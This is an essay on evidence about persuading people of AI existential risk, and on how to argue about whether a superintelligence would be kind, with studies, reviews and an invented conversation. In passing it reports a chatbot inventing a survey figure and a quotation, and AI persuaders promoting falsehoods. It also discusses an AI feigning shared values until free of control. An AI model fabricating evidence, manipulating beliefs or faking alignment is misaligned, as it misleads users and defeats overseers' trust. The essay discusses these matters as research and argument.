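Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap that large between the share who raised it and the share who lowered it would still appear about once in 15 tries.

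As a control, some people read an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. They rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising estimates of the danger. One reader sensibly suggested that it really is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. If so, people's ratings of how compelling an argument is are weak evidence of whether it supports the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

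Surprisingly, among the other arguments, those about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised risk estimates most, ahead of those about new kinds of agents with bad goals. The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because it included the experts' estimate of around 5%, which was lower than many participants' own.

Counterarguments may have lowered people's estimates. In the first round, which had 40 people, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Later rounds left out the objections, and estimates rose overall. This evidence is only suggestive because the first round was small and participants weren't randomly assigned to see the objections.

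Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained greater than concern about extinction. This is good evidence that worry about existential risk does not displace worry about present harms. But headlines contain little argument, so the study can't show how people respond to reasons.

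In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physics teacher, put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among people who knew a little about the topic beforehand and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

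The audience members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, fewer than half of them answered both surveys, and there was no control group. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was one of the two researchers. The pattern among newcomers makes sense because they had the most to learn, but newcomers also have the fewest objections ready.

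Films and articles can bring a subject to mind without changing what anyone thinks of it. A commenter on the forum post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people of the danger) described surveys that asked people for the three most likely causes of human extinction before and after they read an opinion piece or watched a video. Between 30% and 65% counted as "converted" because they added AI to their list or moved it up. But someone who has just watched a video about AI will naturally think of AI, and a person can rank it first while still considering extinction almost impossible.

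Advocates also want to know what makes people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked lowest. The researchers campaign on AI. They measured which messages people preferred, not what people believed or later did. Someone could find a message about extinction convincing and still be more willing to sign a petition about their child's school.

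### A chatbot that rates itself

The weakest evidence comes from a chatbot built to explain why AI threatens humanity. Users were asked how helpful a reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". On its website, the AI Safety and Governance Fund reports an average score of 4.46 out of 10 and a median of 5, and says that users moved "nearly halfway" towards completely changing their minds.

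That scale combines helpfulness with persuasion, but a reply can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, says that the figures came from 24 ratings, one of them a zero from a person who already agreed. Nobody asked users what they believed beforehand, there was no control group, and users who left a rating may differ from those who didn't. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the chatbot changes minds.

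In the replies to the announcement on another forum, one user reported that the chatbot had cited a survey figure of 69% and a quotation that did not exist in the paper it named. Samin answered that the chatbot had said openly in the same conversation that most researchers don't expect catastrophe, and that most conversations are about arguments, not surveys. Both points can be true, and they fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a model pushed to supply facts will sometimes invent them.

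### From settled facts to a disputed forecast

When someone stops believing that NASA faked the moon landings, they have moved towards the truth. When someone raises their estimate of the danger from AI, or lowers it, nobody can say whether they have. The Harvard event illustrates the problem. Suppose that q is the right probability, given everything anyone now knows, and measure error by squared distance. Then the average estimate improved only if

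(0.569 − q)² < (0.505 − q)²,

which means only if q is above about 0.537. In a 2023 survey that asked nearly the same question, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If they were right, the event made its audience less accurate. If Soares is right, it made them more accurate, but by too little. The audience also became more confident, which would be an improvement only if they had moved in the right direction.

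The same holds for the belief that a superintelligence would be kind by nature. A lecture that persuaded everyone to drop it would not have helped them if one of the arguments for it turned out to be sound. So a study that reports only how far people's views moved leaves out the most important thing, which is whether those views became more accurate.

Other differences make it harder to apply these results to arguments about superintelligence. Participants in the conspiracy studies started with a belief of about 80 out of 100, while the people Myers and Everett questioned thought, on average, only that intelligence makes a machine somewhat more moral, so they have less room to move. The AI in the conspiracy studies could also cite many specific facts, such as the rod along the top of the flag on the moon. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a person arguing about one has far fewer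 facts to cite.

Many of the steps in these arguments have answers that people can check. The orthogonality thesis is not a claim that AI will be hostile, as anyone can confirm by reading Bostrom. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, ethics professors did not clearly behave better than their colleagues. An internalist about moral judgement can accept that a stronger desire may outweigh moral motivation. The research on refutation texts and corrections should carry over fairly well to points like these, because they are true whatever superintelligence turns out to be like.

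This suggests a better experiment than those above. Researchers could randomly give people either a short explanation of the difference between knowing what is right and caring about it, or an unrelated text. Participants could then answer Myers and Everett's questions about OmegaAI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design, in which AI experts read one of four passages, including a news article that did not mention existential risk. If the explanation worked, those who read it should still expect a cleverer machine to understand morality better, but be less quick to assume that it also cares more.

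A harder test would be to give the same people two new arguments with the same missing step, one concluding that AI will be kind and the other that it will be cruel. People who had learned to reason about the subject would find the gap in both, while those who had only picked up a new opinion would find it only in the argument whose conclusion they disliked.

### Helping someone reason

Those two groups of readers also differ ethically. A person who helps someone reason gives them what they need to judge the question, including the best opposing arguments, and has succeeded even if the listener disagrees for a good reason. Someone who only wants agreement will use whatever produces it. A person can still help while arguing openly for a view, because the listener knows what the speaker wants and can look for the weak points.

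One test is whether the method would work equally well for a falsehood. A reader asked Samin whether his chatbot could just as easily persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. He replied that its success depends on being right, but also that he was keeping its instructions private because someone could change them to argue for anything. Experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues support his worry more than his assurance, because an AI that wasn't instructed to be accurate was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them.

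Scruples of this kind matter because people can't examine a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet and have to rely on the speaker's honesty. A campaign that loses their trust may not get it back in time. Some advocates would call these scruples a luxury, since nobody gives a balanced account of the evidence before shouting that a building is on fire. But people who hear that shout can soon look for smoke themselves.

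Honesty also seems to hinder persuasion less than advocates might fear. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about as much when the AI only tried to inform people as when it tried to persuade them, and telling people in advance that it would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. However, these results come from a subject where nearly all the evidence is on one side.

Being candid about objections can work against the speaker's own view. This may have happened when AI Impacts listed objections next to its arguments, and most readers who changed their estimates lowered them. A writer who wanted only to raise estimates would leave the objections out, but one who wanted to help readers reason would keep them in and ask whether readers had weighed them well.

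## How to answer the arguments in conversation

Someone who wants to help another person reason about superintelligence can start by finding out which argument the person holds and restating it until the person accepts the restatement. The next steps are to grant whatever is true in the argument, name the one premise it depends on, ask what would support that premise, and offer a single example.

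People often hold several of these arguments at once, so it can take a while to find out which ones their view depends on. The forum user aidalahlou asked why nobody seems to discuss an AI that is misaligned but wise, and gave three reasons to take the idea seriously. The first was that a truly superior agent would question the goal of turning the world into a paperclip factory. The second was that more computing power might bring wisdom, meaning humility, moderation and wariness of permanent outcomes. The third was that being better than humans at everything might "by definition" include being better at goodness. These reasons have different weak points, so it helps to ask whether the person would still expect kindness if one of them turned out to be false. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) calls such a claim a "crux" if two people disagree about it and either would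 adopt the other's view after changing their mind on it.

The restatement has to be as careful as the original. aidalahlou calls a wise superintelligence a "non-trivial possibility" without predicting one, and favours some kind of pause in AI development. Replying that we can't race ahead on a mere hope would therefore answer a position aidalahlou doesn't hold. A fairer restatement is "You think a mind that could outthink us might ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and drop it if it wasn't."

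Someone who grants a claim can't argue later as if it were false, so granting a point goes further than politely acknowledging it. *Handling Common Reactions*, by the campaign group ControlAI, advises supporters to "Acknowledge the concern" when someone says the danger sounds like science fiction, and then to talk about what AI can already do. That acknowledgment doesn't commit the speaker to anything. A speaker could instead grant a specific claim, for instance that almost any agent has reason to be wary of permanent outcomes, since it can't undo them.

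It's better to challenge one weak premise even when there are three, because a person who hears three objections can answer the easiest and reasonably feel they have defended the argument. The next step is to ask a question they could answer well. "What would we see in today's systems if that were true?" invites evidence, while "So you think Stalin was stupid?" does not. An example should come last, when both people can see the gap in the argument that it illustrates. If it comes first, they will probably argue about the example.

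### A concession, a premise and a question

| Argument | Fair concession | Weakest premise | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be wise | It would make far fewer mistakes about what harms people | Motivation: better judgement brings better aims | Which parts of wisdom does a mind need in order to plan well? |
| It would know moral truth | There may well be moral facts, and it might know more of them than we do | Motivation: knowing what is right changes what it wants | What would make it act on a moral fact that got in the way of its goal? |
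| It would find us interesting | A curious mind would probably want to study people | People: only living, free people would satisfy its curiosity | What could it learn from people living well that it couldn't learn from records? |
| Sparing us would be cheap | Once it was secure, it would lose only a tiny share of its resources | Priority: it wants us alive more than it wants that share | Why would it make even a small sacrifice for us while it still depended on Earth? |
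| It would gain by trading with us | Both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything | Priority: trading goes on paying better than taking | What would we have that it could neither make nor take? |
| It would see that all minds are one | The boundary between selves may be shallower than it feels | People: a mind that saw us as part of itself would treat each of us well | Would it ever sacrifice one part of itself for the rest? |
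| It learned kindness from us | Today's models are mostly helpful, and training can make them more so | Priority: the kindness outweighs other goals once the system has great power | What do models do when kindness gets in the way of their task? |

The concessions should be sincere. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* suggests that an AI might leave humans alone merely because they could be useful one day. Someone answering the argument can accept that and still ask how long that reason would last.

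### A conversation about cruelty

In this invented conversation, Walt, a retired bus driver, is having coffee with his neighbour Petra, who has read a good deal about AI.

"I can't get worked up about it," Walt said. "Anything that intelligent would be above cruelty."

Petra asked whether he meant that it would know cruelty was wrong, or that it would have no use for it.

"It'd have no use for nastiness. I drove a bus for thirty years and met plenty of nasty people, and every one of them was frightened of something or wanted to feel big. What would a thing like that be frightened of?"

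"So cruelty comes from weakness, and it wouldn't have the weaknesses."

"That's it."

"I think that's mostly right," Petra said. "I don't expect it to enjoy hurting anyone. But when you say it would be above cruelty, do you mean only that it wouldn't be spiteful, or also that we'd be all right?"

Walt supposed he meant that we'd be all right.

"I'm unsure about that part. We'll only be all right if it cares whether we get hurt, and something can be free of spite and still not care. What makes you think it would?"

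"Not minding is a weakness too. Half the harm I saw came from people not looking, not from spite. They'd pull out in front of the bus because they were on the phone. Something that clever would always be looking."

"I agree it would have fewer accidents than we do. But people who build a dam count the houses that will end up under the water, and they still flood the valley."

"They rehouse people, though."

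"Where the law makes them."

"Some would do it anyway. You talk as if this thing turns up from nowhere, not caring about anybody. It's read everything we ever wrote, and people spend all day teaching it manners. The one on my phone says sorry and stops if I say it's upset me. Why should I assume the clever one starts out not caring?"

Petra paused. "You shouldn't. I was assuming it without giving you a reason. The ones we have don't start from nothing, and that makes me more hopeful than I sounded."

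"Well, then."

"But is it the cleverness that does it, or the teaching?"

Walt turned his cup round. "The teaching, I suppose. You could teach a clever one to be a swine."

"What would convince you that the teaching had stuck?"

"If it did the decent thing when it lost by it, and thought nobody was looking. Same as with people."

Petra said that would matter a lot to her too. She asked how likely he thought a superintelligence was to treat people well.

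"When I sat down, I'd have said there was a nine in ten chance that a superintelligence would be kind. Now I'd say three in ten from intelligence alone, and about six in ten if people teach it as well."

"I'd have said four in ten this morning," said Petra. "I'd say five now."

Petra could grant Walt's opening claim, because the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on it being cruel. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that people who fear superintelligence expect it to be "incomprehensibly alien" rather than malicious.

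She had an answer to Walt's point about people not looking, but none to his point about teaching. Grace (2022) makes a more careful version of the teaching point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, responding to Yudkowsky's claim that leaving a single thing, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Grace says that a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a system trained on photographs of faces almost never does. A system that learned values from plenty of examples might come similarly close to ours. Grace allows that it might instead understand its situation and pretend to share our values until it was free. Walt's proposed evidence, decent behaviour when the system thinks nobody is looking, addresses that possibility.

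### When the other person already agrees

Petra never mentioned the orthogonality thesis, and it wouldn't have helped. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but Walt had initially put the chance of kindness at nine in ten, not at certainty.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* came out of several conversations in which its author doubted how great the danger was. The other people responded by paraphrasing Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, which is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Grace says the argument for danger has to show that superhuman systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible for us, and that the systems will be able to take control. She finds gaps in this argument. For example, a system might plan and forecast for Walmart, much as a manager does, without trying to control everything that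 could affect Walmart's profits.

In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why people who lose sleep over one catastrophe don't worry about the others. In his reply, which Caplan reprinted in *So Far*, Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which one Caplan denied. One combined the claim that AIs are not "automatically nice" with several more technical claims. Another was that an AI could destroy us without hating us, because it had a use for our atoms. The other two were that AI might gain ability very rapidly, and that all this made unfriendly AI a critical problem.

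Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that an AI could hurt people without hating them, though he found the technical claims too "jargony" to judge. He doubted that an AI would gain ability so fast, and he rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is, and certainly not humanity. He said Yudkowsky needed a further premise, such as "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." Caplan found that plausible too, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, a prospect that scared him no more than the nasty governments we already have.

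Yudkowsky had argued for a claim that Caplan readily conceded. Caplan's demand for a probability with a date was fair, and Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter. He refused to name a year, though he said he seemed to be planning for something between 8 and 40 years away.

He then asked a much better question. Did Caplan think that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, that it would never become much smarter, or that one would exist only if a government built it on purpose? Another commenter, John, noticed that Caplan's answers were in tension. If an AI with an indifferent goal would harm people, a developer could produce a dangerous one by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan could hold both views only if he thought such accidents were unlikely. The participants would have reached the disagreement sooner if they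 had started by asking how likely such accidents were.

### Analogies and guesses about motives

Repeating a comparison that a listener has already rejected can also lose that listener. In October 2025 a reader called dvd, whose background is in social science and national security, posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which favoured energy-rich food and left us with a taste for sweetness, so we now eat sucralose, a sweetener with no energy. The reviewer objected that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". Evolution was "trying" to get us to reproduce, dvd argued, and obesity is bad for fertility, so sucralose may bring us closer to evolution's goal.

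Comparisons with animals have the same trouble. In each example below, the speaker chose an animal that suited the conclusion. dvd is far cleverer than the mosquitoes in the back yard and would willingly kill them, but doesn't spray because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. Under Caplan's reply, a commenter quoted Schmidhuber's remark that people don't exterminate ants, except the few that invade their homes. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the objection that we don't kill all the cows by noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived.

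Once a listener has rejected the ants or the paperclips, the answerer should make the point without them. Petra did this by saying that something can be free of spite and still not mind when people get hurt, so Walt had to deal with the claim itself.

Guessing why someone believes something is usually a worse way to argue than offering a poor analogy. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk that fear of superintelligence resembles a long line of failed prophecies that the world was about to be transformed. MIRI answered that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

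MIRI also says that a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false. "You're a clown" works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but "What you said implies that 0 = 1" works only against the second. Diagnosing someone's psychology nearly always fails this test, as the insult does. ControlAI suggests pointing to "impossible" technologies that became real, which has a similar weakness because anyone could list just as many promised technologies that never arrived.

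People who suspect a speaker's motives can still change their minds when they see evidence. dvd had suspected that talk of extinction helped AI executives by making their products sound impressive, but came to find Yudkowsky and Soares more credible because their proposal would threaten the companies' profits.

### Readers of the same book

dvd found their certainty harder to accept. The book moved dvd towards worrying about extinction, but dvd writes that it "definitely did not convince me" that building superintelligence would kill everyone. dvd asks why an AI would want to survive, why its drives would be unlimited, and why there would be no period in which an AI might be able to kill us but might also lose.

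A commenter then asked whether the book had at least established a 5–10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. At first dvd declined to give a number. Later dvd accepted at least a 10% chance that more than half of all people would die or suffer severely, and said they would instantly press a pause button that had no side effects. But dvd thought the book's title set an unreasonably high burden of proof.

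A Spanish reader, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* a couple of months later, finished the book "not persuaded". The reviewer distrusted the book's confident tone and complained that it cites experts who share its authors' fears but elsewhere portrays the field as deluded alchemists. The reviewer still put the risk at about one in five, which they called absurdly high and enough to require strong countermeasures. Both reviewers would count as failures if the only measure were agreement with the book's title, but both took the danger seriously enough to want something done about it.

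Yudkowsky and Soares give an argument for their confidence in *Are you just pessimistic?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that nobody can forecast by counting hopeful and gloomy stories. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end with exactly eight whales left in the world, all purple, but that outcome would still be very unlikely unless somebody powerful was aiming for it. They think a good outcome from superintelligence is a similarly narrow target. They are right about counting stories. But many developers are aiming for a good outcome, so the disagreement is about how well developers can aim.

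The two also say that fifty-fifty odds would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Someone who claims certainty has to defend far more than that practical conclusion requires, and retreating later can look like changing the subject. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one side argued that a double-digit chance of ruin was hard to rule out, and the other replied that the book had not argued for a 10% chance.

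The blogger cipher changed his mind while reading the same book. After 49 pages he thought its arguments simplistic, and he never accepted that OpenAI's o1 "wanted" to succeed in the hacking test, since it might just have been lucky. The problem of aligning a superintelligence with its makers' intentions persuaded him most. The engineering cases also helped, especially a detailed account of how the Chernobyl reactor's design failed to allow for a combination of unusual conditions. The history of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants made him admit he had been complacent. The book's story of an AI takeover also made the danger easier for him to accept, although he found enormous holes in the plot.

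cipher also repaired a premise he disliked. He had objected that the book merely assumes an AI would want to stay switched on. By the end he had decided that this needn't be true of every AI, because companies are deliberately building systems that act with a purpose and make choices for us. He might have got there sooner if someone had asked what was bothering him. All three reviewers chose to read the book and write about it, so their accounts suggest what can move a reader but not how often it does.

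### Telling whether it worked

A conversation has worked if the person can state the missing premise in their own words and give a considered probability, whether it rose or fell. Agreement is a poor test of this. For example, dvd wasn't convinced, but set out three premises that the book had left unsupported, gave a minimum probability and defined what it covered. cipher was convinced and identified the premise that mattered, but gave no probability of disaster.

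A considered probability has parts that the person can check against one another. Walt gave 0.3 for kindness from intelligence alone and 0.6 for kindness by any route. If q is the chance that teaching succeeds where intelligence by itself does not, then

0.3 + 0.7 × q = 0.6,

so q is about 0.43. If Walt thinks developers have a better chance than that, he should raise his total, and if he thinks they have a worse one, he should lower it. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the writer revises such parts separately. On what the writer calls fairly weak evidence, the credence for "intelligence yields moral goodness" went down. Over the past year, though, the writer had become more optimistic that humans would spot a misaligned AI and stop it. The two decimal places in the title add nothing, but the separate revisions show where new evidence would matter.

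A bet can also reveal a probability, though only roughly. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, still scoffs at the idea that AI will wipe us out, while noting that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He has paid a man named Greg Colburn $250. If the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030, Colburn will pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation. Let p be the chance that it ends by then. Ignoring interest, Colburn gains on average if

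250 > 500 × (1 − p),

which means if p is above 0.5. He might accept at a lower probability because he has a use for the money now or wants to make a point. And Caplan could win the bet simply because nobody had built a superintelligence by 2030, so it reveals little about how he thinks one would treat us.

People also say they agree because they want the conversation to end. A better check would be to ask Walt a week later to explain to a friend why being above cruelty might not be enough. Petra should likewise be able to state Walt's argument as he would and say why it raised her own estimate.
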